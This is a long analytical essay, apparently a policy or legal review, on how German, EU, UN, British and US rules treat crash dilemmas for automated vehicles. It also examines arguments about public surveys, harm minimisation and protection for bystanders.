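The most natural reading is that "vulnerability" refers to how someone is travelling. Elsewhere in the same annex, the European Commission uses "vulnerable road users" for groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, and the parent regulation defines the term similarly. A person on foot has no seat belt, airbag or steel frame, whatever their age, and the same person is much better protected on a bus. Vulnerability in this sense depends on the situation, so a vehicle can be designed to take account of it without valuing anyone's life less.

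The two points also apply at different times. Vulnerability should shape the whole strategy for avoiding and mitigating collisions, including how hard to brake and when to start. The ban applies only once the vehicle will endanger somebody's life whatever it does. If the two conflict at that stage, the manufacturer has to follow the ban, because it is worded with "shall" and the point on vulnerability with "should".

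This still allows vehicles to take age into account before a dilemma arises. German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and elderly people, and the Road Traffic Act requires automated vehicles to obey the rules for drivers. A vehicle in Germany may therefore have to recognise a child at the kerb and slow down for her, then ignore her age half a second later if it must hit either her or an adult. The two requirements are compatible because slowing down protects the child without harming anyone else, whereas choosing to spare her would harm the adult.

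Estimates of injury are more difficult. Suppose the software calculates that an impact at 30 km/h would probably kill an 80-year-old man but only injure a 30-year-old, and steers towards the younger man. This minimises risk without ranking one life above the other, and the software would also protect a young man with an equally fragile body. But the German government listed physical constitution among the forbidden characteristics, and the European ban covers "any weighting" on such a basis, so this calculation probably breaks both rules. Using the impact speed, or whether each person is in a car or on foot, would be much safer legally.

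### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They differ mainly in which countries they address. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Countries that vote for a regulation under the 1998 agreement commit to considering it through their own procedures.

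Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. According to a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Under the January 2026 draft, vehicles were to aim to mitigate the severity of collisions they could not avoid. On its own, that wording does not determine whom a vehicle should hit. "Severity" could mean the speed of impact, the worst injury to any one person or the total harm to everyone, and minimizing one may not minimize the others. Most engineers would probably take the clause to be about braking, which reduces all three.

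The guidance that accompanies the rules, dated 13 November 2026, doesn't seem to cover choosing between people either. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the guidance's topics, which range from definitions and test methods to monitoring after vehicles are in use. Choosing between people is not on the list, though it could come up in the part on critical situations. The working group planned the next phase of the rules at its October meeting, and the papers for that meeting covered subjects such as remote support and how a driver takes back control.

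One of those papers bears indirectly on the European ban. In it, Japan proposed examining systems in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do, because outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches a decision. An inspector can confirm that a formula contains no term for age, but a model trained on human driving might swerve more sharply for children without any engineer having intended it. It is not obvious whether such a system "provides for" weighting by age, or how an authority would detect such weighting.

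The difference between the UN and EU rules could matter under mutual recognition. If the UN rules do not ban weighing lives by personal characteristics, a vehicle approved under them in another country might meet the UN standard but violate the European one. The EU would then have to add its own clause as a requirement or accept vehicles that were never checked against it.

### Britain and the United States

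Great Britain has chosen a general safety standard instead of a rule for choosing between victims. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government said in 2025 that it wanted the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The standard is demanding for everyday driving but gives little guidance in a crash dilemma. A careful driver who can't stop in time might brake and hit three people or swerve and hit one, and few courts would find either choice incompetent.

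In the United States, Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law regulated crash dilemmas. Arizona, for example, requires driverless vehicles to obey traffic laws and to reach a safe state if the system fails. In July 2026 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The proposed chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs cover emergency responders, work zones, behaviour after a crash and other topics, but none is about choosing whom to protect. For now, a manufacturer's main legal concern is that a court may find the vehicle defective after someone is hurt.

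The most specific rules apply in places where hardly any driverless vehicles operate. Waymo's fleet drives mainly in American cities, which have no such rules.

### Three cases under each set of rules

In three cases, a vehicle can no longer stop. In the first, it must hit either three people or one. In the second, it must hit either a child or an adult, who are equally easy to reach. In the third, it must either hit a pedestrian or drive into a barrier and kill its passenger.

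| Rules | Three people or one | Child or adult | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| German act and ordinance | Must brake; may perhaps steer towards the one | Must not choose by age | Must not put the passenger first; need not sacrifice him |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Must minimise risks, by an undefined measure | Must not choose by age | Must not put the passenger first; should consider the pedestrian's vulnerability |
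| UN draft of January 2026 | Must aim for a less severe collision, also undefined | Not settled by the severity clause | Not settled by the severity clause |
| British and American law | Left to the manufacturer, within general safety law | Left to the manufacturer, within general safety law | Left to the manufacturer, within general safety law |

The European duty to minimise risks does not settle the first case, because the European Commission did not write that risks should be added up. Suppose that anyone the vehicle hits has a 60% chance of dying. Staying in the lane would cause 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 expected deaths and swerving would cause 0.6, so a manufacturer that adds up the risks will make the vehicle swerve. A manufacturer could instead try to keep the highest risk to any one person as low as possible. That risk is 60% on either path, so its software would need another criterion for choosing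 between them.

If the one person is on the pavement, the law gives manufacturers a reason not to make the vehicle swerve. German and European law both require vehicles to obey traffic rules, which normally keep them off the pavement, and German law creates no duty to make a swerve that endangers that person. The rules don't explicitly forbid the swerve. But a manufacturer whose vehicle brakes in its lane faces fairly little legal risk in Germany, while one whose vehicle swerves risks the courts finding a ban on offsetting lives in the constitution.

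The clearest case is a choice between hitting a child and hitting an adult. A vehicle in Germany, or one with a European approval, may not spare the child because of her age, even if the public would prefer it. The manufacturer still needs some other way for the vehicle to choose. It could have the vehicle stay in its lane, take the path with the lower impact speed or even pick at random. It could not use the child's small size as a proxy for her age, because the German list of prohibited criteria also includes physical constitution.

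If hitting the barrier would injure the passenger but not kill him, the German act leads to the same result as the code. The act gives the pedestrian's life priority over the passenger's health, so the vehicle should hit the barrier. The ordinance's duty to swerve does not cover this case, but an ordinance cannot override an act.

German and European law prohibit software that saves a passenger because he is the passenger, even if hitting the barrier would kill him. Many participants in the American surveys would rather have bought a car with such software. The law doesn't require the vehicle to kill him, however, and a manufacturer might adopt a rule that never mentions passengers, such as always braking in the lane. Because the people in front of a vehicle are outside it, this rule would save the passenger nearly every time. The regulation doesn't specify whether a court should consider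 the rule's purpose or its results when deciding if it "subordinates" the pedestrian.

### Should the law decide?

Kirchmair objects that the German act, like the code, does not address numbers. He argues from the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about, such as limiting drivers' blood alcohol. In his view, this duty prevents a state from letting companies decide whose life a vehicle will risk, because companies, unlike drivers, cannot plead an emergency. He also expects manufacturers to avoid the subject for as long as they can, because no answer helps to sell cars.

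He adds that declining to legislate isn't neutral. Suppose three people are in the lane, one is beside it, and anyone the vehicle hits will die. A law that orders vehicles to hit the smaller group makes the state partly responsible for one death. A law that orders them to stay in the lane leads to three deaths, and one that orders a random choice leads to two on average. Without a law, a company chooses one of these policies.

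Kirchmair thinks the duty to protect life may well favour the larger group, even if people in the smaller one are almost certain to die, but he does not claim that Article 2 requires this. He concedes that a law favouring the larger group would interfere with the right to life of the people sacrificed under it, and that the Convention's listed exceptions, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, do not cover such a law. Only the European Court of Human Rights could settle the matter, and it might leave each country some freedom to decide.

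Kirchmair argues more convincingly that states must regulate the vehicles than that they must settle this choice. European law already requires automated vehicles to be no more dangerous overall than comparable vehicles with human drivers, and that will affect far more lives than any rule about rare dilemmas. As Kirchmair notes, states do not have to remove every danger from the road. His complaint about who makes the decision is harder to answer. Someone will decide what happens to the three people and the one, and it is odd for the law to forbid manufacturers to consider their ages but let them decide whether the number of people matters.

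The German government's reason for holding back does not answer this complaint. Although no statute could list every dilemma, a rule that vehicles should endanger as few people as possible, or that they should never swerve at a bystander, would be just as general as parliament's ban on weighing personal characteristics.

The danger of prediction errors is a better reason, and it also supports the Commission's caution. If the law required vehicles to steer towards the smaller group, every manufacturer would have to build that manoeuvre, however unreliable its sensors. Leaving the choice open lets a cautious company keep its vehicles in their lane, but it also lets an overconfident company have its vehicles swerve. The danger of error is therefore a reason not to require such swerves, but it is not a reason to permit them when the person in the new path would otherwise have been safe.

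There is also a political reason. A European rule has to work both in Germany, which interprets dignity strictly, and in Austria, where legal scholars disagree about offsetting lives. Requiring vehicles to count lives, or forbidding it, would probably have delayed a regulation that was mostly about other things. In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission also declined to prescribe answers to dilemmas and recommended involving the public instead.

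These reasons would be more convincing if the public could find out what manufacturers have chosen. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must describe to the approval authority how their systems behave in emergencies, but pedestrians have no obvious way to learn what a passing vehicle would do.

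## What preferences and rules each offer a regulator

To decide whether the law should let a vehicle take account of how many people are in its path, a regulator can draw on public preferences or on rules like those of the German commission. When people can also choose equal treatment, their answers come fairly close to minimising harm, with some extra weight for those who obey the law and perhaps for children. Both the preferences and the rules need a lot more work before an engineer can build anything from them.

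### What each needs before it can work

Harm minimisation needs predictions, a scale of harm, and weights for the different people at risk. Suppose an automated bus with standing passengers comes up behind a wobbling cyclist. If it brakes gently, it has a 1% chance of killing her. If it brakes hard, she is safe, but there is a 50% chance that a passenger will fall and break a leg.

If one death counts as much as 100 broken legs, gentle braking has an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and hard braking 0.5, so the bus should brake hard. If a death counts as only 20 broken legs, the expected harm of gentle braking falls to 0.2, and the bus should brake gently. A wrong prediction can also reverse the answer. If the real chance of killing the cyclist is 0.3%, gentle braking has an expected harm of only 0.3 even when a death counts as 100 broken legs, and the bus is wrong to brake hard. The weights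 determine whether a passenger's broken leg counts as much as a cyclist's. A survey could in principle supply both the scale and the weights, but the Moral Machine cannot supply the scale because all its collisions are fatal.

Rules need clear categories, an order of priority and exceptions. The German act ranks life above health, which seems to require the bus to brake hard. But it is unclear whether a 1% chance of death counts as endangering a life under the act. If any chance counted, the bus would have to brake hard near almost every cyclist, and nobody could safely stand in it. The regulator therefore has to set a threshold, and so decide how many broken legs to accept to prevent a small chance of death. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) lists value-laden terms in the ethics of automated driving that still need a technical definition.

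Exceptions to traffic rules matter in ordinary traffic. If a van breaks down beside a solid centre line, a vehicle that never crosses such lines will wait behind it until somebody tows the van away. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group appointed by the European Commission calls traffic rules "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves" (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group asks regulators to consider when to change a rule, when to let the vehicle break it, and when a human should take over and decide.

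### Unforeseen situations and consistent answers

Harm minimisation covers more situations in principle than a simple rule does, but it depends more on accurate predictions. Suppose a sofa falls off a lorry in front of an automated car on a motorway, with a motorcyclist in the next lane. No survey or ordinance covers this case. Harm minimisation still gives an answer, because it only needs an estimate of the harm on each path. But these estimates are least reliable in strange situations, and the software may be poor at predicting what happens when a car hits a sofa at 110 km/h. A rule that the car must brake and stay out of occupied lanes doesn't need these estimates. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance if the sofa has a steel frame and the motorcyclist could easily have moved aside.

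Consistency is a bigger problem for preferences. Germany belongs to the Moral Machine's Western cluster and France to its Southern one, so a car that followed each cluster's preferences would favour the young more strongly after crossing from Germany into France. Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest worldwide preferences, for humans, for more lives and for the young, as building blocks for a discussion of universal machine ethics. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, reply that the strongest preferences are not the same everywhere. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for the young was weaker than the one for people who obey the law, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for people of higher status was nearly as strong as the one for the young.

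Majorities can even contradict themselves within one country. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups, which rank a child, two pensioners and a passenger as follows:

| Group | Save first | Save second | Save last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Child | Pensioners | Passenger |
| B | Pensioners | Passenger | Child |
| C | Passenger | Child | Pensioners |

If two thirds of the public would save a child before pensioners, two thirds the pensioners before a passenger, and two thirds the passenger before the child, no single ranking agrees with all three majorities. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. A formula that gives each person a score, like the one Sütfeld and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices, produces a single ranking but overrules at least one of the majorities.

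Rules can apply in the same way across national borders, as the European ban on weighting people by personal characteristics does, but they can still conflict with each other. The German commission's rules protect both passengers and uninvolved people, but in its example of a hillside road, a vehicle cannot protect both.

### Checking before approval and answering for a crash

An authority can test compliance with a ban on weighting by age quite directly. On a test track, it could make a vehicle choose 400 times between hitting a child-sized dummy and an adult-sized one, swapping their positions at random. If size makes no difference, the vehicle should hit each dummy about 200 times, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than 20. If it hit the child-sized dummy only 120 times, the manufacturer would have to explain why. Passing the test would be evidence that the vehicle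 ignores age, but would not prove that it does so in the rain or in heavy traffic.

Harm minimisation is harder to check before approval, because the authority also has to know whether the vehicle's estimates are right. It could collect the moments when a vehicle estimated a 1% chance of a collision and check whether about 1% of them led to a collision. But this test would require a lot of driving and some actual collisions, and nobody can observe what would have happened on the paths the vehicle did not take.

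More evidence becomes available once many vehicles are on the road. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, imagine one car whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose accidents kill seven. Statistics from thousands of cars would reveal the difference, though no single manoeuvre would. Many regulators have already acted on similar evidence by banning bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some cars, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

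The ratio of pedestrian to passenger deaths can be misleading on its own. If one car kills 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, and another kills 2 passengers and 14 pedestrians over the same distance, the second has the worse ratio but is safer for both groups. A regulator would need to see both death counts.

After a crash, a rule usually makes it easier to decide who is responsible. Suppose three cyclists fall in the road, and an automated car swerves around them, mounts the pavement and kills a man waiting for a bus. If the law forbids vehicles to swerve at people on the pavement, a court only has to establish that the car swerved at him. If the law requires harm minimisation, the court must reconstruct what the software estimated in half a second and decide whether those estimates were reasonable. The manufacturer might have done everything correctly, even though the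 man would have survived under a different policy.

The manufacturer could not defend itself in a negligence case just by showing that most people would have wanted the car to swerve. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court explained that judges decide this by applying a legal standard, and that evidence of how real people would have behaved is irrelevant. A statute that required the swerve would protect the manufacturer, but could leave the man's family with nobody to sue. The European expert group therefore recommended working out everyone's obligations in advance, requiring those involved to explain what happened, and considering schemes that compensate victims even if nobody is at fault.

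### Why ask the public

A government can use surveys to predict which rules the public may not accept. Suppose a vehicle must hit either a six-year-old or a man of 80, and it kills the child because European law forbids it to consider their ages. This could set off the backlash that Awad and colleagues predicted. But if the vehicle had killed the man because a survey ranked him lower, his family would be outraged too, and with better reason. Surveys do not show that it would be right to prevent the backlash by causing the family's outrage.

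Bonnefon and colleagues argue that public opinion matters even if ethicists agree on the best policy, because people who dislike the policy can refuse to buy the vehicles and so cancel the benefits. They take no position on whether governments should follow people's preferences or try to change them, but officials need to know those preferences in either case.

This is a good reason to conduct surveys, but it gives buyers more influence than pedestrians, because buyers can refuse a car that might sacrifice them, while pedestrians cannot opt out of other people's cars. A government that worried only about sales would tend to favour passengers. Letting each owner choose the settings would not help, because, as Savulescu and colleagues point out, many would choose to save people like themselves or their own families.

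Some people worry that discussing crash dilemmas will frighten the public. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested this with 369 Americans, some of whom read three dilemmas before answering questions about automated vehicles, while the rest read them afterwards. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them first made no detectable difference to how safe they expected the vehicles to be or how likely they were to buy one. But reading three short dilemmas is much milder than seeing news of a real death, so the result is weak evidence about whether such a death would cause a backlash.

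Savulescu and colleagues also make a democratic argument for considering public preferences. They think that when a government is still choosing between policies, the public's preference for one counts in its favour. They accept that a law can be legitimate without majority support, provided that the public takes part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. Officials cannot simply leave the matter to moral philosophers, because philosophers' theories disagree and rest partly on their own intuitions. Ignoring everyone else's intuitions would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Paulo and colleagues add that researchers have found no evidence that philosophical training makes moral judgments less sensitive to the wording or order of the cases.

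### What a majority cannot authorise

The philosopher John Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, thinks the Moral Machine is worthless as a guide to policy. He attributes a four-step argument to its creators:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Claim popular acceptance for these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that they are the best solutions.
3. Treat the public's agreement as moral permission.
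4. Conclude that vehicles may be programmed to spare or condemn people outside them when their deaths will save the vehicle and its occupants.

Harris rejects every step and compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He thinks public morality develops slowly through history, culture and personal experience, while the website collects instant, uninformed reactions.

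Harris also cites two English cases. In the first, from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors faced a murder charge for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they did so to save lives. In the second, from 2000, judges considered whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would kill the weaker one. They allowed it, but only after long and careful legal argument. Harris thinks that imposing death on innocent people requires this kind of deliberation.

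However, the third and fourth steps do not summarise the Moral Machine fairly. Members of its team wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that people's preferences do not necessarily lead to wise or just policy. Visitors to the website favoured pedestrians over passengers in about 55% of choices, so their answers do not support sacrificing pedestrians to save passengers.

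Paulo and colleagues reply that existing law cannot settle what a new law should be, because parliaments can change the law. They also point out that Harris's cases concern emergencies rather than a general policy. Savulescu and his co-authors add that the occupants of a vehicle that loses control are usually as blameless as the people outside, and that the choice may be between two groups of bystanders. None of these replies addresses Harris's strongest objection, which is about instant reactions.

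Critics also object on human rights grounds. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights, including the right to life. They argue that if a country's vehicles always hit the old to spare the young, the law no longer protects the lives of old and young equally, and that a majority cannot authorise this.

This objection is strong against some survey results and weak against others. Article 14 lists sex, social origin and property, so a programmed preference for women over men, or for executives over homeless people, would be very hard to defend. It does not list age, though "other status" could include it. Being alone in a lane is not a status, so the discrimination objection does not rule out the preference for saving more lives, although the right to life may still be an obstacle to a law based on that preference.

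An automated vehicle's software always selects a path, so critics are wrong when they sometimes add that each person has an even chance of surviving as long as nobody programs the choice. If the vehicle always stays in its lane, the people there have no better chance than old people would have under a policy that favoured the young. The important difference is that a policy based on age would put the same people at a disadvantage in every dilemma, whereas nobody is always the person in the lane.

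### Testing a preference against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues look for a position between following surveys and ignoring them. They start from reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Bergmann and colleagues had already recommended a similar method for automated vehicles, in which intuitions, political norms and ethical positions can all be adjusted.

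In Savulescu and colleagues' collective version, survey data replace one person's judgments, and policymakers reason with ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and citizens. They first screen the data for bias, misunderstanding and unrepresentative samples. Then, without trying to find the true moral theory, they check how many serious theories support each remaining preference. They should discard a preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is, and give considerable weight to one that both the public and several theories support.

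The preference for saving more lives passes the first stage fairly easily. Savulescu and colleagues argue that the Moral Machine's size partly makes up for its unrepresentative sample, since no characteristic recorded in its survey of visitors reversed any preference. They also say that it made no difference whether people read the written description or relied on the pictures. The effects were actually stronger among people who opened the description, but that doesn't cast doubt on the preference. People also still prefer to save more lives when they can choose equal treatment.

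At the second stage, Savulescu and colleagues compare the preference with three theories. Utilitarians and contractualists both favour saving more people. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know which person in the dilemma they would be. Someone who is equally likely to be any of four people has a 75% chance of surviving if the vehicle spares the group of three, and 25% if it spares the one.

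The third theory is Kantianism, which Savulescu and colleagues interpret as forbidding trade-offs between people's rights. A Kantian might toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance of survival, or refuse to let the vehicle change course to hit an uninvolved person. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey on intensive care in which only two of 109 people would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. They conclude that there is a strong case for letting the preference for saving more lives shape policy.

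This is convincing for people already in the vehicle's path, but much less so for the woman on the pavement. Doctors who treat five patients instead of one do not kill the one, so their choice is a poor guide to whether a vehicle should turn towards somebody who was safe. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine did not report how responsibility for the danger should count, and that contractualists may care about what each person deserves. The count of theories also depends on how one describes them. Foot believed in strict duties and still thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, so it is not clear that the third theory is opposed.

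The preference for people of higher status fails the first stage of Savulescu and colleagues' method, though they do not work through this case themselves. That stage requires preferences to hold up when the question is presented differently, and most people who favoured executives in a forced choice wanted equal treatment once that was an option.

If the preference for sparing executives over homeless people had survived screening, the second stage would not clearly have ruled it out. Kantians would reject it, but Savulescu and colleagues think utilitarians and contractualists may favour a young person because she has more life ahead of her. Homeless people die much younger on average than executives, so the same reasoning gives some support to sparing the executive. A utilitarian could reply that a vehicle cannot identify executives reliably, and that people would fear and resent a system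 that ranked them by wealth. These are good objections, but they depend on facts about technology and society, so they might not hold everywhere.

The same problem affects the paper's treatment of sex. The paper says all three theories reject sex as a criterion because men's and women's lives have broadly equal future value. But women live several years longer than men on average, so this is true only if the regulator decides not to count a difference of a few years.

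The procedure is therefore good at removing preferences that depend on a badly designed question, but less good at settling conflicts between theories. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. In a later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu writes that it is still not exactly clear how to decide whether to revise a theory or an intuition when they conflict. The procedure's recommendations must also be constitutional, and in Germany a recommendation to decide by the number of lives saved might not be.

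### The European experts' answer

Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, chaired the 14-member expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020, but none of the group's 20 recommendations, as worded, relies on a survey result. The group bases them on the principles of the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It wants the public to participate, with continual public deliberation supporting further work. This partly answers Harris's complaint about instant reactions, because it treats people as participants in a discussion rather than as a source of data.

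The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a vehicle does in a crash dilemma. It proposed judging vehicles by how they distribute risk at all times, including in ordinary driving. Under this proposal, a vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma can be ethical if it "emerges organically" from a distribution of risk that aims at safer roads and equality between categories of road users. In another recommendation, the group said that vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users.

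The aim of safer roads is close to harm minimisation, while the aim of equality limits how a manufacturer may reduce harm. These aims can conflict. Suppose a city's automated vehicles seriously injure 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians a year, and a software update would change this to 4 passengers and 12 pedestrians. The total would fall from 20 to 16, but pedestrians would be worse off, both in absolute terms and relative to passengers. The recommendation includes both aims but does not rank them, so it gives a reason for the update and a reason against it.

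The group's approach would also allow a vehicle to steer towards one person instead of three, if this follows from the way it always distributes risk. This could kill someone waiting for a bus, even though nobody had written an instruction to sacrifice that person. A regulator who adopted the recommendation would therefore still have to decide whether people on the pavement need protection that no reduction in total risk can override.

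## Whether everyone could agree beforehand to harm minimisation

One way to decide is to ask what everyone, including pedestrians on the pavement, would have accepted before any journey began, when nobody knew where they would be in a crash. If minimising deaths lowers each person's own risk, everyone has a selfish reason to want it, and nobody has to claim that saving three people justifies the death of a fourth. This would be a hybrid approach, because the software would count lives but its justification would be the benefit to each person separately.

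The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reasoned this way, provided the software reduced every road user's risk equally. The argument's appeal is partly political, because citizens of liberal democracies hold reasonable but incompatible moral views, as Brändle and Schmidt (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, and a Kantian would not have to become a utilitarian to accept an argument from self-interest.

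### The bargain in numbers

Suppose that a vehicle must hit either three people or one, and that anyone it hits will die. Four people are each equally likely to be in any of the four places. Before they know their places, each has a 3/4 chance of dying if the vehicle will hit the three, and a 1/4 chance if it will hit the one. All four should prefer the policy of hitting the one, even if they care only about themselves.

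The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning since 1953 to argue about how a just society should distribute resources. He imagined a person with an equal chance, 1/N, of occupying each position in a community of N people. Her expected benefit is the sum of the benefits in all the positions divided by N, which is the average benefit, so if she chooses what is best for herself, she also chooses what is best on average. In the crash, if surviving counts as 1 and dying as 0, the average is 1/4 when the vehicle hits the three and 3/4 when it hits the one.

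In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) find this reasoning in Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument that the law should require harm minimisation. Hübner and White note that Harsanyi told people to disregard their own position because fairness required it, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat ignorance as a fact about traffic, since nobody can foresee their place in a future accident. Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore depends on whether people's chances really are equal.

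### Road users who are usually alone

If a courier who cycles alone all day were involved in a crash of this kind, she might have a 70% chance of being the lone person and a 30% chance of being one of the three. Her risk of death in the crash would then be 30% if vehicles always hit the three and 70% if they always hit the one. Harm minimisation would more than double her risk, so she has no selfish reason to agree to it.

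The argument holds even if the chances are somewhat unequal. Someone who would be the lone person in a share *q* of these crashes faces a risk of *q* under harm minimisation and 1 − *q* under the opposite policy, so harm minimisation is better for everyone whose share is below one half. With equal chances, each person's share would be only one quarter. But the Commission's condition is stricter, because it requires everyone to gain equally. Harm minimisation cuts the risk from 75% to 25% for a person with a share of 25%, but only from 60% to 40% for a person with a share of 40%. Hardly any safety measure would pass if everyone had to gain the same amount. A more workable condition is that nobody's risk may rise, but the courier's case still fails it.

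Plenty of real people probably resemble her, including motorcyclists, people who walk home from night shifts and workers repairing a verge. Bus passengers, families and school parties are more often in the larger group. Ordinary crash records don't give the exact shares, because they show whom a vehicle hit but not whom it could have hit instead. People who are nearly always on the pavement have even less to gain from a rule that lets vehicles swerve there. Such a rule adds a danger for a man who seldom goes further than the bench outside his building, and removes almost none. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, Hevelke (2016) counts higher risks for particular groups and bad incentives among the central problems with software that weighs potential victims against each other.

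A manufacturer might reply that the courier gains from automation as a whole. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill 30 in every million lone cyclists a year, that automated vehicles which always brake in their lane would kill 6, and that vehicles which minimise harm would kill 7. Either kind of automated vehicle would make her much safer than she is today. That justifies replacing human drivers, but she still has a reason to ask for vehicles that always brake in their lane. In return for her accepting harm minimisation, the manufacturer could offer her more room when overtaking, which might reduce the deaths from 7 to 5. If other road users would grant the extra room only on that condition, she has a reason to accept both.

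The other reply, Harsanyi's, is that the courier should disregard her job and imagine that she could be anyone. Her share is then 25% by stipulation, and on that assumption harm minimisation lowers everyone's risk. However, the argument no longer appeals to her actual interests. It requires her to be impartial between herself and others, as a utilitarian would have done from the start, and it justifies her extra risk by the lower risks of others. It is hard to see how that avoids the complaint about offsetting lives.

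Experiments also suggest that such ignorance is difficult to imagine. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave people dilemmas about automated vehicles in conditions modelled on Harsanyi and on John Rawls. People's judgments changed when they imagined not knowing their own position, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information. They also made fewer utilitarian choices when they were themselves involved in the dilemma.

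### The survival lottery

Hübner and White raise an objection that would apply even if everyone were equally exposed to risk. In 1975 John Harris, who later criticised the Moral Machine, imagined a society that gives everyone a lottery number. Whenever two or more patients need different organs to survive, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it and distribute the organs. Fewer people die, so everyone's chance of a long life improves, and everyone has the same selfish reason to accept the lottery as to accept harm minimisation on the road. Yet hardly anybody thinks this reason would make the killings acceptable.

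Supporters of harm minimisation can say that the cases differ, because a vehicle that cannot stop will hit somebody whatever its software does, while the doctors could leave the healthy person alone. This is a good answer for people who are all in the vehicle's path. But it relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so supporters who give it concede that lower risk for everyone is not enough. It also does not cover the woman on the pavement, because the vehicle could leave her alone too.

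Hübner and White conclude that vehicles should minimise harm among people already involved in a crash and give special protection to those who are not. They define an uninvolved person in two ways. The first definition covers anybody who would be unharmed if the vehicle took no action. The second depends on people's claims and comes from a 1976 paper by Thomson. She imagined a mayor who has to decide where a runaway trolley goes. Five railway workmen on one track had been warned that it was dangerous and received higher wages for working there. A picnicker on another track had been invited by the mayor and promised safety. The picnicker has a stronger claim on the mayor than the workmen do. On this definition, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe and did not choose to enter traffic.

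The definitions differ on how to classify a motorcyclist in the next lane, who would be safe if the vehicle did not swerve but has chosen to ride in traffic. They also differ on a child on the pavement when a car is already sliding towards her. Hübner and White do not choose between the definitions, so a regulator would have to. Lawlor's position in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2022) protects more people. He argues that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid somebody in its path unless it can do so without putting anyone else at risk, even if it would be right to divert the trolley in the standard case. He bases this on how morality and law distribute responsibility on the road.

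Hübner and White argue that self-interest cannot justify any such protection, because a person who wants the best odds of survival might be a bystander as easily as anyone else. This seems too quick, since they themselves say that some people want to be certain that in some places no vehicle will ever target them. Suppose that swerving onto pavements would save two lives a year in a city of a million people. Forbidding such swerves would then add an average of two in a million to each resident's annual risk of death, and many might accept that in return for the guarantee. People bargaining in advance could agree that vehicles should minimise deaths on the road but never swerve onto the pavement to do so.

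### Consent and the victim's complaint

Nobody actually makes this bargain. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the idea that airline passengers consent to being shot down, and a pedestrian who leaves her house consents to even less. The argument can do without actual consent if each person has a good reason to accept the rule, as with compulsory vaccination. Its strength then depends on how good those reasons are, which is a problem in the courier's case because his reasons are poor.

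Even someone who had good reason to accept the rule may object when it leads to her death. Philosophers who follow T. M. Scanlon hold that a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, but they disagree about when to compare people's objections. On the *ex ante* view, objections depend on the risk each person faces beforehand. If the rule lowered the victim's risk, she had no reasonable objection to it, however badly things turned out. On the *ex post* view, objections depend on what people eventually suffer, so she can object that she loses her life.

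*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices ought to be compensated. If a fair risk left the victim with no complaint, paying her family would seem generous rather than obligatory.

The *ex post* view has the opposite problem, because it seems to forbid too much. Somebody will die on almost any busy road, and that death is worse than the inconvenience anybody else would suffer if the road closed. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view as tenable but accepts that it needs an answer to this objection. The view also does not clearly favour harm minimisation in a crash. If we compare objections person by person, none of the three has a stronger objection than the lone victim, because each of them would lose one life, as she would. The numbers matter only if we may add the objections together,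 which opponents of offsetting lives deny.

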